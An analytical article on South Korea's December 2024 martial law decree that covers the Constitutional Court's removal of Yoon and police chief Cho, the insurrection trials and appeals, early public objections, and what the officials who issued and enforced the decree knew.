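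The Constitutional Court removed Yoon after accepting all five grounds for his impeachment: his declaration of martial law, the decree issued under it, his use of troops and police against the National Assembly, his order to search the National Election Commission, and his attempt to have judges tracked down. The court found that he had declared martial law without a real emergency or proper procedure, and that the decree blocked the Assembly from using its power to end martial law.

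The court found that Yoon told the defence minister to send troops to the National Assembly, and then ordered commanders to drag out the people inside before enough members had gathered for a vote. The police blockade kept some members out. The defence minister told the head of the Defense Counterintelligence Command, the military's internal security agency, to locate 14 people for possible arrest, including the Speaker and party leaders. Yoon phoned the deputy head of the civilian intelligence service and told him to support the command, which then asked the service where the 14 were.

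The court held that these orders obstructed the Assembly's right to end martial law and violated its members' rights to deliberate and vote and their protection from arrest. It also held that tracking party leaders infringed the freedom of parties to operate, and that making soldiers, whose job is to defend the country, face ordinary citizens for a political purpose violated the political neutrality of the armed forces.

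In December 2025, the court also removed Cho Ji-ho over his involvement in martial law, making him the first national police chief it had removed, according to Star Tribune's *South Korea's Constitutional Court removes police chief over martial law involvement*.

Yoon had the defence minister send troops to inspect the National Election Commission's computer system. The troops controlled access to the building, took the phones of the staff on duty and photographed the equipment. The court called this a warrantless search and seizure and an attack on the Commission's independence.

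Martial law can relax the rules on warrants only if it is lawful, and the court had already found that it was not, so a defender can't use it to excuse the soldiers' lack of warrants. The finding on the Commission's independence is even harder to dispute, because the Commission has its own chapter in the constitution, and Article 77(3) does not list its powers among the subjects for special measures.

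The people the military wanted to trace included a former chief justice and recently retired Supreme Court justices. The Constitutional Court reasoned that tracking them could harm judicial independence, because judges still on the bench would learn that the executive might arrest them too over a ruling it disliked.

### What the decree added to the case for removal

After finding five violations, the court considered how serious they were. It held that sending troops against the Assembly denied popular sovereignty and democracy, and that searching the Election Commission disregarded the constitution's structure of government. It said the decree had "broadly infringed on citizens' fundamental rights", in Asia Business Daily's translation.

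Without the decree, the case would have been mostly about a president attacking other institutions. The decree extended the case to everyone in the country. The court also treated issuing the decree as the infringement, without considering how many people had obeyed it or suffered under it.

The court took the same approach to the failure of martial law as a whole. The Assembly had been able to vote quickly because citizens resisted and many soldiers and police held back, against Yoon's orders. The court held that this did not make his violations any less serious. Judging gravity by what a president attempts is sensible, because if an attempt succeeded completely, there would probably be no working court left to judge him.

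The court also considered past abuses of emergency power. According to Won, the judgment lists those under Rhee Syngman in 1952, Park Chung-hee in 1971, 1972 and 1979, and Chun Doo-hwan and Roh Tae-woo in 1980. South Koreans had come to believe that such abuses were over, and the court counted the shock of their return against Yoon. It concluded that the benefit of removing him "overwhelmingly" outweighed the harm.

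### How much rested on the text

Someone with just the decree and the constitution on 3 December could have reached only part of this judgment.

| Ground | What the public could see that night | What took later evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Declaration | Yoon's stated reasons | The cabinet meeting and the missing signatures |
| Troops and police | The blockade and the break-in, live on television | The order to drag members out, the telephone calls and the list of names |
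| Decree | Its full wording | Yoon's part in preparing it |
| Election Commission | Nothing in the decree | What the soldiers did inside, and on whose orders |
| Tracking of judges | Nothing in the decree | Almost everything |

The decree is the only ground for removal that rests mainly on a text. The court still needed more than the text to hold Yoon responsible, because General Park had signed the decree. Yoon's responsibility matters in deciding whether he should lose office, but it doesn't affect whether the decree was valid.

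The court's finding that Yoon ordered commanders to remove lawmakers relied heavily on testimony from people who had received his orders. Two of the most important witnesses were Kwak Jong-geun, who led the army's special forces, and Hong Jang-won, the deputy intelligence chief whom Yoon had telephoned. Yoon's side disputed their testimony, but the court accepted it (The Asia Business Daily's *All 8 Judges Unanimously "Dismiss President Yoon Seok-yeol"*).

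The justices did not fully agree on how to handle such evidence. Criminal courts restrict hearsay, meaning second-hand evidence such as an investigator's record of what a witness told him. Justices Lee Mi-seon and Kim Hyeong-du wrote that the court may relax this rule in an impeachment, while Justices Kim Bok-hyeong and Jo Han-chang wrote that it should apply the rule more strictly in future cases. On a separate issue, Justice Jeong Hyeong-sik wanted parliament to limit the number of impeachment attempts. The Assembly had failed to impeach Yoon on its first attempt and succeeded a week later in a new session, which was lawful because the ban on reintroducing a rejected motion covers only a single session.

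All five justices still voted to remove Yoon, and nobody on the court dissented on the merits. A stricter hearsay rule would probably not have changed the outcome. The address, the decree and the television footage were not hearsay, and the defence minister, the police chief and the prime minister all testified in person.

It is harder to say whether the decree alone would have justified removal, because the court weighed the five grounds together and never considered that question. There is a good case that the decree would have passed the gravity test, since an order to shut down the legislature concerns the core of the constitution much more directly than Roh's breach of neutrality did. But Yoon's claim that the decree was only a warning would have been more believable if he had sent no troops to enforce it. A person deciding whether the decree was lawful could leave this problem aside,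 because gravity matters only to the president's removal, and an order beyond the commander's powers is unlawful even if nobody loses office over it.

### The conviction for insurrection

On 19 February 2026 the Seoul Central District Court convicted Yoon of leading an insurrection and sentenced him to life imprisonment. The crime requires a riot, meaning force on a scale that disturbs the peace of a region, and the purpose of subverting the constitution.

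One reason the judges refused to treat every unlawful declaration of martial law as insurrection was that such a rule could deter a president from using the army in a real emergency, according to Verfassungsblog's *The Price of Constitutional Subversion* (2026). A president who misjudges an emergency or skips the cabinet meeting has violated the constitution and may lose his office, but that alone does not make him guilty of insurrection, which is punishable by death.

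Yoon's decisive act was sending the army to stop the Assembly from working. Just Security's *The Judicial Reckoning for the Abuse of Presidential Power in Korea* explains that armed soldiers, scuffles at the building, and vehicles and equipment for making arrests were enough to count as a riot, even without bloodshed. The president's constitutional power to declare martial law did not excuse Yoon, because he had used it to disable another constitutional body. As the leader, he was also responsible for the whole operation, including acts he had not individually ordered.

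In his defence, the president repeatedly said he had needed to warn the nation about the Assembly's "anti-state" conduct, and the judges took this as evidence that he meant to paralyse it. That inference looks weaker than the rest of their reasoning. The troops' orders are much better evidence of his intent than these statements, since a president can think a parliament dangerous without planning to shut it down.

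The court sentenced the former defence minister, Kim Yong-hyun, to 30 years in prison and Cho, the police chief, to 12. It acquitted a retired colonel and a senior police official because the evidence did not show that they knew of this purpose and agreed to it.

The law allows only death or life imprisonment for leading an insurrection, and prosecutors had asked for death. The judges chose life, noting in Yoon's favour that the plan was not especially sophisticated, that he had no criminal record, and that there had been efforts to limit live ammunition and physical force, although the limited violence had not prevented his removal from office. They counted his failure to apologise and his refusal to attend some hearings against him.

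### The appeal

Both sides appealed. The case paused while Yoon and Kim tried unsuccessfully to have the appeal judges replaced. On 29 October 2026 the special counsel again asked for the death penalty, arguing that a life sentence was too lenient (The Korea Times' *Special counsel again seeks death penalty for ex-President Yoon over martial law* (2026)).

In a 79-minute closing statement on 5 November, Yoon said that blocking the Assembly for a single day could not amount to disabling it for a considerable period, and that he had neither the means nor any reason to do more, according to 한 (2026), in *[12·3 계엄 2년] '내란 우두머리' 1심 무기징역 윤석열…한덕수는 파기환송*. This is his best point, but it is irrelevant if the crime depends on what he intended, as the trial court held.

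Two weeks later the Supreme Court ruled on Han Duck-soo, and its decision both hurts and helps Yoon. Xinhua's *S. Korea's top court overturns ruling, orders retrial* (2026) reports that the court treated what Han did after the declaration, such as pressing ministers to sign the paperwork, as taking part in an insurrection. That makes it hard for Yoon to argue that no insurrection happened. But the court cleared Han over his part in summoning ministers beforehand, and it required strict proof that he had the purpose of subverting the constitution at the time of each act. Yoon's lawyers can ask for equally strict proof of his purpose, although the evidence of his orders is far more direct.

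On 4 December 2026 the Seoul High Court cut Yoon's sentence from 30 years to 23 in the separate case over drone flights towards North Korea, but called the plan to provoke the North highly reprehensible (The Korea Times' *Ex-President Yoon gets reduced 23-year term over NK drone incursion charges* (2026)).

Yoon's insurrection conviction is not yet final. *Two years after martial law* (Hwang, 2026) reports that the High Court will rule on it on 26 January 2027. Either side can then appeal to the Supreme Court. An acquittal would not give Yoon his office back, because the Constitutional Court's judgment did not depend on the criminal charge and no other court can overturn it.

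## Who called the decree unconstitutional that night, and how quickly?

Lee Jae-myung, the leader of the opposition Democratic Party, called martial law unconstitutional about half an hour after Yoon's address, and the Korean Bar Association did the same around midnight. Lee must have meant the declaration, because General Park had not yet released the decree. Eight press and broadcasting groups made the first objection to the decree's wording that can be dated, probably before the Assembly voted at 01:01, and so within about an hour and a half of the decree's release.

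These people could all reach their view from public information: the televised address, the constitution and, from some point between 23:25 and 23:34, the decree. *South Korea's Political Turmoil* (Kim, Hong and colleagues, 2024), a timeline by a Washington institute, gives most of the times for the party leaders. Most of the lawyers' statements come from The Asia Business Daily's *Bar Association and Minbyeon Issue Urgent Statement on Martial Law*.

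| When (Korean time) | Who | Ground | Refers to the decree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22:40 to 22:49 | Han Dong-hoon, leader of Yoon's People Power Party | None reported; he called the declaration "wrong" | No, not yet public |
| 22:40 to 22:56 | Lee Jae-myung | None reported beyond "unconstitutional"; the Assembly must vote to end martial law | No, not yet public |
| About midnight | Korean Bar Association | No emergency; duty to lift on request | Not in its reported words |
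| Night of 3 December | Minbyun (Lawyers for a Democratic Society) | No emergency | Not in its reported words |
| Same night, with members already shut out | Seoul Bar Association | No emergency; obstruction of the Assembly's vote | Not in its reported words |
| 3 December | Amnesty International | "Not clear" that there was an emergency | Yes, through media reports |
| 4 December, probably before 01:01 | Eight press and broadcasting groups | No emergency; ban on politics and control of the media | Yes |
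| Early on 4 December | Kim Woong, former prosecutor and lawmaker | Ban on the Assembly | Yes, in substance |
| 4 December, after the vote | Han Dong-hoon again | Duty to lift on request | No |
| 4 December | Kim Seon-taek, law professor at Korea University | Procedure; ban on the Assembly | Yes |
| 5 December | Park Beom-gye, Democratic Party lawmaker | Ban on the Assembly | Yes |

### The first half hour

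Sources disagree about when Lee spoke, but they may all be right. Inquirer's *What unfolded on Tuesday night in Seoul* (2024) and Ahram Online's *24 hours of chaos* put his first appeal at 22:40, while Kim and colleagues put it at 22:56. He was live-streaming from a car on his way to parliament, and the stream lasted nearly 23 minutes (Rising and Kim, 2024, *6 hours of anger, bravery and defiance*). If he started at 22:40, he would still have been talking at 22:56.

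AFP's *S. Korea opposition leader calls martial law 'illegal'* (2024) quotes Lee telling viewers that the declaration was illegal and invalid. He also warned that the army would very probably try to arrest members of parliament. He had no decree to base his judgment on, and he was far from neutral, since Yoon had just accused Lee's party of paralysing the state.

His party had also been thinking about martial law for months. In September, opposition lawmaker Kim Min-seok claimed that Yoon was considering it, but most people dismissed the idea as fantasy. When lawmakers asked Kim Yong-hyun about it at his confirmation hearing as defence minister that month, he called it "false propaganda", Yun recalls. Preparation may therefore partly explain how quickly Lee responded.

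Han is a better witness in one respect, because he was criticising a president from his own party. According to Chung Min Lee (2024), in *Yoon's Failed Political Coup and South Korea's Mounting Crisis*, Han attacked the declaration at around 22:45, when hardly anyone knew what was going on. But his first reported words were a political judgement, in which he called the declaration wrong and promised to oppose it with the public. He appealed to the constitution after the vote, when he urged Yoon to respect the Assembly's decision and lift martial law at once (The Asia Business Daily's *Handonghun "President, Please Proclaim the Lift of Martial Law*).

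### What the lawyers objected to

The Korean Bar Association, the national lawyers' body, issued its statement about an hour after the decree's official start at 23:00. 한국법률일보 (2025), a legal newspaper, confirms that the statement came out on the day of the declaration. The association quoted the paragraph of Article 77 that requires a war or similar emergency for martial law and the paragraph that obliges the president to lift martial law when the Assembly asks. It wrote that it felt no need even to refute the idea that South Korea was in such an emergency.

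That shows how plain the answer seemed to the association's leaders, but they gave outsiders no reason for it. Minbyun, by contrast, compared the grounds in Yoon's address, such as the impeachment motions, with Article 2 of the Martial Law Act and concluded that they clearly did not meet its requirements. Anyone who had watched the address could have made the same comparison.

The Seoul Bar Association came closest to arguing that clause 1, the ban on the Assembly, was unconstitutional. It objected that the authorities were keeping members out to stop the Assembly from requesting an end to martial law, and it cited the Supreme Court's 1997 judgment on Chun Doo-hwan. Like the main argument against clause 1, its objection rested on Article 77(5), but its reported evidence was the blockade rather than the text of the decree.

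Amnesty International was more cautious. Its statement does not mention the vote, so its staff probably wrote it before 01:01 or soon after. It listed the bans on parliament, parties and demonstrations from media reports, but drew no separate conclusion from the ban on parliament. It warned that handing administrative and judicial powers to the military without good reason would clearly violate international human rights law. An organisation that works on individual rights might easily overlook a defect in the separation of powers.

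### Objections to the decree itself

The eight press and broadcasting groups, among them the Journalists Association of Korea and the National Union of Media Workers, called the decree "anachronistic and unconstitutional". The Asia Business Daily's *Press Group Urgent Statement* (2024) prints their statement in full. They cited the decree's ban on all political activity and its military control of all media and publications. They also demanded that the Assembly immediately pass a resolution against martial law, which suggests that they wrote the statement before the Assembly did so.

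The groups did not single out the Assembly or say which constitutional article the decree violated. They had their own reason to read the decree closely, since clause 3 put their members under army control.

Kim Woong's objection was narrower and more precise. He said that martial law cannot extend to the Assembly's activities and that it was "treason", in Asia Business Daily's translation, for a commander or the police to ban them. He also predicted severe punishment for those at the gates. The newspaper published his remarks after the vote, so he may already have known that the Assembly had met.

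More detailed criticism followed over the next two days. An early opinion piece in The Korea Times said that the commander's powers do not cover the legislature, and that this omission was deliberate because only the legislature can call for an end to martial law. On 5 December Park Beom-gye told the Assembly's defence committee that the decree was unconstitutional, illegal and invalid because it expressly prohibited the Assembly's political activities (The Asia Business Daily's *Opposition*).

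The Asia Business Daily's *What is "Emergency Martial Law"?* appeared while police were surrounding parliament. It set out the emergency requirement, the duty to notify the Assembly and the Assembly's power to end martial law. Ordinary readers could have compared that last rule with clause 1 and seen the conflict that night. The explainer omitted the third paragraph of Article 77, so they still had to open the constitution to check the decree against the list of permitted subjects.

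### Supporters, and people who waited

Yoon had public supporters from the first hour. At 23:16, before the decree was published, Park Jong-cheol, a People Power Party councillor in Busan, posted that he actively supported martial law as a way to root out pro-North Korean spies and prevent administrative paralysis. He later deleted the post, and apologised on 5 December. The Asia Business Daily reported his remarks alongside those of several better-known conservatives.

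One of them, the former lawmaker Min Kyung-wook, wrote that declaring martial law is not unconstitutional because the constitution permits it, though he added that it needs checks against abuse. He cited Ukraine in 2022, the Philippines in 2017 and Myanmar in 2023 as examples. These give his argument little support, because Ukraine faced an invasion and the Philippines an armed rebellion, while South Korea had no such emergency, and Myanmar was under a military regime.

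Kim So-yeon, a lawyer, argued that Yoon had used a power the constitution gave him and had then lifted martial law when the Assembly asked, as the constitution requires. Her argument fairly describes how Article 77 is meant to work, but it leaves out the decree, which would have prevented the Assembly from making that request if members had obeyed it.

Others were less concerned with the law. Hwang Kyo-ahn, a former prime minister and acting president, called on 4 December for the arrest of Han and of Speaker Woo Won-shik, who had led the vote (The Asia Business Daily's *Hwang Kyo-an "Woo Won-sik and Han Dong-hoon Who Obstructed the President*). He wrote that he did "not exactly support" martial law, but that pro-North Korean leftists were destroying the country. The commentator Kim Gap-soo claimed that soldiers had not kept lawmakers out, which is hard to reconcile with the footage of members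 climbing the fence.

Some people withheld judgement. In Yohan, then a People Power Party lawmaker, later admitted that he had believed there was a reason for martial law, and called what emerged afterwards humiliating (The Asia Business Daily's *In Yohan Resigns from National Assembly*). At the defence committee on 5 December, ruling party members including Im Jong-deuk objected that it was too early to speak of treason because there had been no legal decision. No court would rule for another four months. That was a good reason not to call Yoon a criminal, but a broadcaster that had the text of the decree could not wait for a court to rule.

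### Lawyers divided over the crime

On 4 December The Asia Business Daily reported that the dominant view among lawyers was that Yoon had not met the constitutional requirements, but that they disagreed over whether he had committed insurrection. The Korea Times' *Aftermath of impeachment* (2024) gives the opposing arguments of two law professors. Lee In-ho of Chung-Ang University accepted that the declaration might be unconstitutional but argued against punishment, because by the same logic members of parliament who pass unconstitutional laws should be punished too. Han In-sub of Seoul National University thought it was insurrection, because troops and police had tried to stop the Assembly from making a demand that the president was bound to obey.

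Yun's claim on 6 December that most law professors nearly agreed on insurrection therefore looks a little too strong. Agreement that the declaration was unconstitutional was wider and extended abroad. On 4 December the heads of Korean studies at 13 North American universities called it a direct violation of the constitution, arguing that the country faced nothing like a war (The Asia Business Daily's *Directors of Korean Studies Institutes at Harvard, Stanford, and Others* (2024)).

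The following week, People Power Party lawmaker Yoon Sang-hyun defended President Yoon by citing a 2010 Supreme Court ruling to argue that judges should respect such political decisions. The Korea Times pointed out that the court had struck down an emergency decree in that case.

### What the public thought

On 4 December the polling firm Realmeter asked 504 people about the declaration. It found that 73.6% favoured impeaching Yoon and 24.0% opposed it, while 69.5% thought the declaration amounted to insurrection and 24.9% did not (The Asia Business Daily's *73.6% Support Impeachment of President Yoon*). Conservatives split almost evenly on impeachment, 50.4% to 48.0%. Only 4.8% of the people Realmeter tried to reach took part in the automated survey, so the angriest people might have been overrepresented. But Gallup Korea found a similar overall result a week later, with 75% for impeachment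 and 21% against.

Party loyalty had a large effect on opinion by then. In the Gallup survey of 10 to 12 December, People Power Party supporters opposed impeachment by 66% to 27% (The Korea Times' *Yoon's approval rating sinks to all-time low of 11%* (2024)). In a Hankook Research survey late that month, 98% of Democratic Party supporters said Yoon had committed treason, while 81% of People Power Party supporters said he had not (The Korea Times' *Korea divided* (2024)). By 7 to 9 January, support for impeachment in Gallup's polling had fallen to 64% and opposition had risen to 32%, according to The Asia Business Daily.

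The drop probably had more to do with politics than law, since the text of the decree did not change between December and January. Cho Jin-man, a political scientist at Duksung Women's University, attributed the unity of Yoon's party largely to dislike of Lee Jae-myung and fear of what he would do in power.

These surveys are also a poor measure of whether people thought the declaration was unconstitutional, because the pollsters asked about removal from office and about a crime. A person could think the declaration unlawful and still answer no to both. Han Dong-hoon, for example, opposed the declaration within half an hour but promised on 5 December to work against impeachment. He did not call for Yoon's suspension until the next day.

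### Speed and agreement as evidence

The statements made before 01:01 deserve the most weight because nobody knew yet how the night would end, so they cannot reflect hindsight. Once the decree was out, the Bar Association and the press groups also risked arrest without a warrant for speaking. Criticism on the afternoon of 4 December was much less risky, and by then Yoon's supporters had reason to keep quiet, as the Busan councillor found out.

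Fewer people worked the question out for themselves than the number of critics suggests. The civic group People's Solidarity for Participatory Democracy condemned the declaration in almost the same sentence as Minbyun, including the reference to Article 2, so the two statements are little more evidence than one would be. Lawyers who were unsure had no reason to issue a statement.

Experts can also make confident claims before the facts are clear. Kim Seon-taek said on 4 December that Yoon had declared martial law without a State Council meeting. Ministers had met, though they did not really deliberate.

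Most early critics argued that there was no emergency, which was obvious to people who had spent that Tuesday in South Korea. A reader who didn't know conditions there would have had less evidence that the decree was unconstitutional. The record contains no clause-by-clause comparison of the decree with Article 77 from the first minutes after its release. Lawyers may simply have seen no need for one, because a decree issued under an invalid declaration has no force whatever its wording.

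The response of Yoon's defenders is better evidence that clause 1 was plainly unlawful. In their reported remarks of 3 to 5 December, they spoke of North Korea, election fraud, the budget and the president's right to declare martial law, but none of them argued that a general may shut down parliament. The closest thing to a defence of the clause came at the end of the month, when lawyers for the former defence minister, Kim Yong-hyun, announced a criminal complaint against Han, Lee and another lawmaker. The Asia Business Daily reported that they accused the three of breaking clause 1 by arranging for Han to enter the Assembly building for political activities, an accusation that assumes the clause was valid.

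## What did those who wrote, issued and enforced the decree know?

Several people who handled the decree doubted its legality before acting on it. General Park asked for a legal review, then issued the decree on the defence minister's word. The national police chief, Cho Ji-ho, at first refused to close the National Assembly because he had no legal basis, but closed it once he had the decree. A Justice Ministry official told his minister that clause 1 conflicted with Article 77(5) of the constitution. Courts have since tried many of those involved, and the criminal verdicts have depended heavily on what prosecutors could prove about each person's knowledge and purpose.

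### The minister and the president

The defence minister, Kim Yong-hyun, testified at Yoon's impeachment trial that he wrote the decree himself, according to Asia Business Daily's *First Witness in Impeachment Trial Kim Yong-hyun*. According to the indictment, as summarised by The Korea Times, he began writing it after a meeting on 24 November 2024 at which Yoon accused the Assembly of sabotage. On 1 December Yoon asked how they could mobilise troops, and Kim handed him finished drafts. Yoon approved the final version the next day.

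China Daily reports that Kim based the decree on past martial law documents, which explains why it closely resembles the older decrees. Anyone reusing those documents in 2024 needed to check them against the 1987 constitution and the 2018 rulings.

On 30 November, Kim assured Yeo In-hyung, who led the Defense Counterintelligence Command, that there was "nothing illegal" about martial law because the president has constitutional emergency powers. That argument supports declaring martial law, but it doesn't justify clause 1 of the decree.

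It is harder to say how much of the decree Yoon took in. Kim testified that Yoon struck out the curfew as outdated and inconvenient for the public but otherwise "just skimmed through" the text. Asia Business Daily's *Kim Yong-hyun Steps Up for Yoon's Security in Constitutional Court Testimony* treats this as an attempt to shield Yoon. Kim's account is not very convincing, because the ban on the Assembly is in the first clause, and a reader who removes one provision because of its effect on the public has thought about what the provisions do.

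Special counsel Cho Eun-suk concluded in December 2025 that the ban was the whole purpose of martial law. According to Yoon Min-sik's *South Korean ex-president Yoon Suk Yeol began preparations for martial law* (2025), Cho found that the president meant to suspend the Assembly by military force and take over its powers through an emergency legislative body, and that preparations had begun by October 2023. If Cho is right, Kim did not carelessly copy clause 1 from an old file.

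### The general's doubts

Park told the Assembly's defence committee on 5 December 2024 that he had learned of martial law from Yoon's address. Kim then told him at a meeting that he was the martial law commander, according to The Korea Times' *Martial law commander unaware of situation until Yoon's public announcement* (2024). In Asia Business Daily's *Who Issued the Martial Law Proclamation*, Park agrees that he first saw the decree between 22:30 and 23:00. 한겨레21 puts the decree's release at 23:23, slightly earlier than Won does, so Park had the text for at least 23 minutes before then.

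Park told Kim that the decree needed a legal review, and Kim answered that it had already had one. Park also asked whether the president had delegated authority to Kim, and Kim said yes. Park then read the decree again with about three other people, who by his account knew as little about martial law as he did. He noticed that the starting time in the draft, 22:00, had passed, changed it to 23:00 and issued the decree.

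Kim's assurance was weak. The deputy defence minister, Kim Seon-ho, told the same committee that, as far as he could confirm, the ministry had not drafted the decree. The ministry's lawyers may therefore never have seen it.

On 8 December, Park told prosecutors more about his hesitation. He said he had passed the decree to the vice-chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and others, asking "Is this right?", and had wished somebody would check it, but that nobody there could judge its legality. He said the harsh verb for punishment, *cheodan*, also troubled him.

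Park may have had help closer at hand than he suggested. He was working in the basement of the Joint Chiefs' building, and the Joint Chiefs have their own martial law division. The army's legal chief, Kim Sang-hwan, also had the job of advising him. Park's early testimony was also incomplete. Asia Business Daily's *Former Minister Kim Yong-hyun and President Park In-su Meeting* says he did not recall before the committee that he had met the defence minister on the afternoon of 3 December, but he later acknowledged the meeting.

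Park argued in his defence that he could not properly take in the decree's contents in an emergency, lacked the ability to judge their legality, and believed the declaration was legitimate. Article 16 of the Criminal Act excuses a person who wrongly believes an act is lawful, but only if the person had a justifiable reason for the mistake. 한겨레21 explains that the Supreme Court asks whether the person had a chance to reflect or make inquiries, and whether a serious effort would have revealed the illegality.

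Under that test, Park's doubts count against him, because he saw that the decree needed legal review but relied on the word of the man pressing him to issue it. A commander facing an invasion might reasonably say that he could not wait for that review, but Park was not responding to an attack.

On 21 September 2026 the Seoul Central District Court sentenced Park to ten years in prison for playing a key role in an insurrection. It convicted him of issuing the decree and asking the police to close the Assembly, according to *'계엄軍 지휘부' 모두 실형...1심 "여인형 18년·이진우 15년* (최, 2026). The judges found too little evidence that he had helped plan martial law, and no proof that he had personally ordered troops to the Assembly. They also gave him credit for forbidding the special forces to use tasers and blank rounds.

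### The police chief and the gates

Cho knew about martial law before the public did. On the evening of the decree, he and the head of the Seoul police met Yoon and the defence minister at a presidential safe house. The Korea Times reports that, according to the indictment, the two police chiefs received written orders there to blockade the Assembly. Cho testified that Yoon gave no specific instructions at the meeting to block the Assembly or arrest its members.

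After the address, about 300 officers took up positions around the Assembly's entrances. Members and citizens protested, and the police briefly let members and staff through. After the Martial Law Command announced its ban on political activity, the police sealed the grounds for more than two hours, according to Newsday (2025).

Cho's account of his phone calls with Park explains the change. He told prosecutors that Park first asked him to "shut" the Assembly completely, and that he refused because there was no basis for it. Park then told him that a decree was coming. Cho later testified that he told Park he would look at the decree and decide. The judges in Yoon's trial put Park's call about the decree at 23:22, a minute before its release. Cho ordered the full closure at about 23:36.

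Park denies mentioning the Assembly. When prosecutors asked whether a police chief who had just heard about the ban would take Park's words as a request to control the Assembly, Park partly conceded the point and added that he was only repeating what the minister had said.

Financial News' *Yoon's Sedition Trial Continues Despite Court Recess* (2025) reports Cho's testimony that he and the police security chief, Im Jeong-ju, had gone through a document containing both the decree and the constitution. Cho concluded that it would be right to follow the decree, and told Im to pass that on to the Seoul police. When a lawyer asked whether he had also warned that they could be arrested for disobeying, Cho was not sure.

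Cho, South Korea's most senior police officer, therefore had both texts and still chose to follow the decree. It isn't clear which articles the document contained. A page with only the list of special measures would have left out the Assembly's right to end martial law. Cho was also under pressure. Park's lawyer has argued that Cho closed the Assembly because the president had phoned him five times, not because of Park's request. Cho refused to answer when the lawyer put this to him in June 2026.

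The president's calls must have mattered, but Cho's first reply to Park suggests that he also wanted a legal basis. The September ruling likewise found that the police checked the decree before beginning the second closure, which kept out everyone, including members. Within a quarter of an hour, Clause 1 had thus affected what the police did.

Cho applied the law correctly to another request that night. When Yoon's lawyers asked him about Yeo's request for the whereabouts of 15 lawmakers, he explained that tracking a person's location requires a court warrant, which nobody had. Police officers deal with warrants every week, but few ever need to know how parliament ends martial law.

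### Why Cho lost his office

On 18 December 2025 the Constitutional Court voted 9 to 0 to remove Cho. The court called the martial law he helped carry out "seriously and clearly unconstitutional", according to Asia Business Daily's *Constitutional Court Unanimously Dismisses Commissioner Cho Jiho 9-0*. Cho had argued that he sent officers to keep order and prevent accidental clashes. The court replied that his order had forced members of parliament to climb fences to get in.

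The justices held that neither his awareness of the situation nor his relationship with the president who had appointed him could justify what he did. A claim that he had not recognised the illegality was "merely an admission that he neglected his duties". By Newsday's account, they also found that he knew perfectly well that the orders were unlawful, so their decision did not rest only on rejecting ignorance as an excuse.

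That standard is demanding, but it makes sense for someone whose job is to enforce the law. It would be unfair to apply it in full to a young constable at the gate, who had no legal staff to call and whose superiors had just told him to follow the decree. The court was deciding whether the national police chief could keep his post, not whether he should go to prison.

### The government's television channel

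Just after the declaration, Lee Eun-woo, the president of KTV, a state-run channel that broadcasts government policy, had staff delete captions in which politicians called martial law illegal and unconstitutional. Asia Business Daily's *Special Prosecutor Requests Arrest Warrant for Former KTV President Lee Eunwoo* reports that he told the head of the editing team to remove all news about politicians' remarks, the parties, the Assembly and the judiciary, and to carry only facts about the country's president, the decree and similar matters.

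Lee gave KTV's broadcasting policy as his reason. He almost certainly knew of the objection to martial law, since the captions he removed contained it. His order also went beyond airing an official text. It left viewers with only one side by removing objections that would have shown them the decree was in dispute.

On 1 June 2026 a court sentenced former KTV director Lee Eunwoo to one year in prison, suspended for two years, for abusing his authority over the captions. On 11 August a second special prosecutor charged him with inciting insurrection by repeatedly broadcasting material that justified martial law between 3 and 13 December 2024. Asia Business Daily's *Comprehensive Special Prosecutor Indicts Former KTV Director Lee Eunwoo Without Detention* reports that the earlier special prosecutor had dropped that accusation, and that the new case overlaps with the first enough to raise a question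 of double jeopardy. In May a judge had refused to have Lee arrested on the same accusation because it was disputable whether the crime had taken place. His conviction over the captions therefore does not show that broadcasting the decree was itself a crime.

### Objections from inside

The ministers who spoke up before the address seem to have talked more about consequences than about the constitution. Lee Sang-min, the interior minister, told parliament two days later that everyone present had expressed concern and that two or three had used the word "opposition". He said many worried about the economy and foreign relations. He maintained that declaring martial law was within the president's powers and not a matter for judges. But Lee was defending his own conduct, and in other accounts ministers warned Yoon about the end of democracy.

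The most exact objection came from Seung Jae-hyun, head of the Justice Ministry's human rights bureau. After the declaration, Justice Minister Park Sung-jae called senior officials to an emergency meeting. Seung testified that he told them clause 1 raised clear legal problems under Article 77(5). He recommended that the ministry review the decree itself. The minister ended the meeting without any particular response, according to Financial News' *Even After Objections That the Martial Law Proclamation Was Unconstitutional and Illegal* (2026).

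Seung gave this evidence more than a year later, in February 2026, and a witness's memory can become more favorable to him in that time. But he wasn't hostile to his former minister, Park Sung-jae. He told the court that Park would have been furious with him if he had wanted to support martial law, and that Park was not. Park denies taking part in an insurrection and says he tried to dissuade the president. If Seung's account is accurate, an official used the two public texts that night to find the central defect in clause 1 and match it to the right paragraph of the constitution.

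Jeong Seong-woo, who ran a department of the Defense Counterintelligence Command, showed that a military officer could get legal advice during the operation. When ordered to send out troops, he asked the command's legal office to review the orders and objected to his superiors several times. He sent his people out but told them not to enter any buildings, and later called them back. These details come from 최 (2026), *계엄 전 '햄버거집 회동' 고급 장교 8명, 1심서 전원 무죄*.

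Like many of the soldiers at the Assembly, Jeong did not refuse outright. The September judgment attributes the lack of direct violence by one commander's troops partly to officers and soldiers who carried out their orders passively. This kind of resistance is safer for a soldier than open refusal, but harder to distinguish from obedience afterwards.

### Convictions and acquittals

The court that convicted Park sentenced four other commanders with him. The Korea Herald's *Court acquits ex-generals accused of planning martial law at burger joint* (2026) reports that another panel of the same court acquitted eight officers, including Jeong, on 30 October 2026 because prosecutors had not proved intent to subvert the constitution. The two panels treated evidence of knowledge in much the same way, despite reaching opposite outcomes.

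| Officer | Result | Evidence about what he knew or intended |
|---|---|---|
| Yeo In-hyung, counterintelligence | 18 years | Met Yoon and the defence minister beforehand; wrote a memo on arresting 14 people and anyone who broke the decree |
| Lee Jin-woo, capital defence | 15 years | Wrote a plan the day before to seal the Assembly with a counter-terrorism unit |
| Moon Sang-ho, military intelligence | 12 years | Sent agents to arrest election officials although his command had no power to investigate in peacetime |
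| Park An-su, martial law commander | 10 years | Issued the decree and asked for the Assembly's closure; no proof that he joined the planning |
| Kwak Jong-geun, special forces | 9 years | Led the effort to stop the vote; did not dispute his intent, and helped investigators from the start |
| Koo Sam-hoe and Bang Jeong-hwan, army generals | Acquitted | Nominal heads of a planned investigation unit, with no details of its work |
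| Kim Jeong-geun, airborne brigade | Acquitted | May have believed that an urgent order to guard election servers was lawful |
| Ahn Mu-seong, airborne brigade | Acquitted | Set out before the decree's release |
| Jeong Seong-woo, counterintelligence | Acquitted | Sought legal review and objected |

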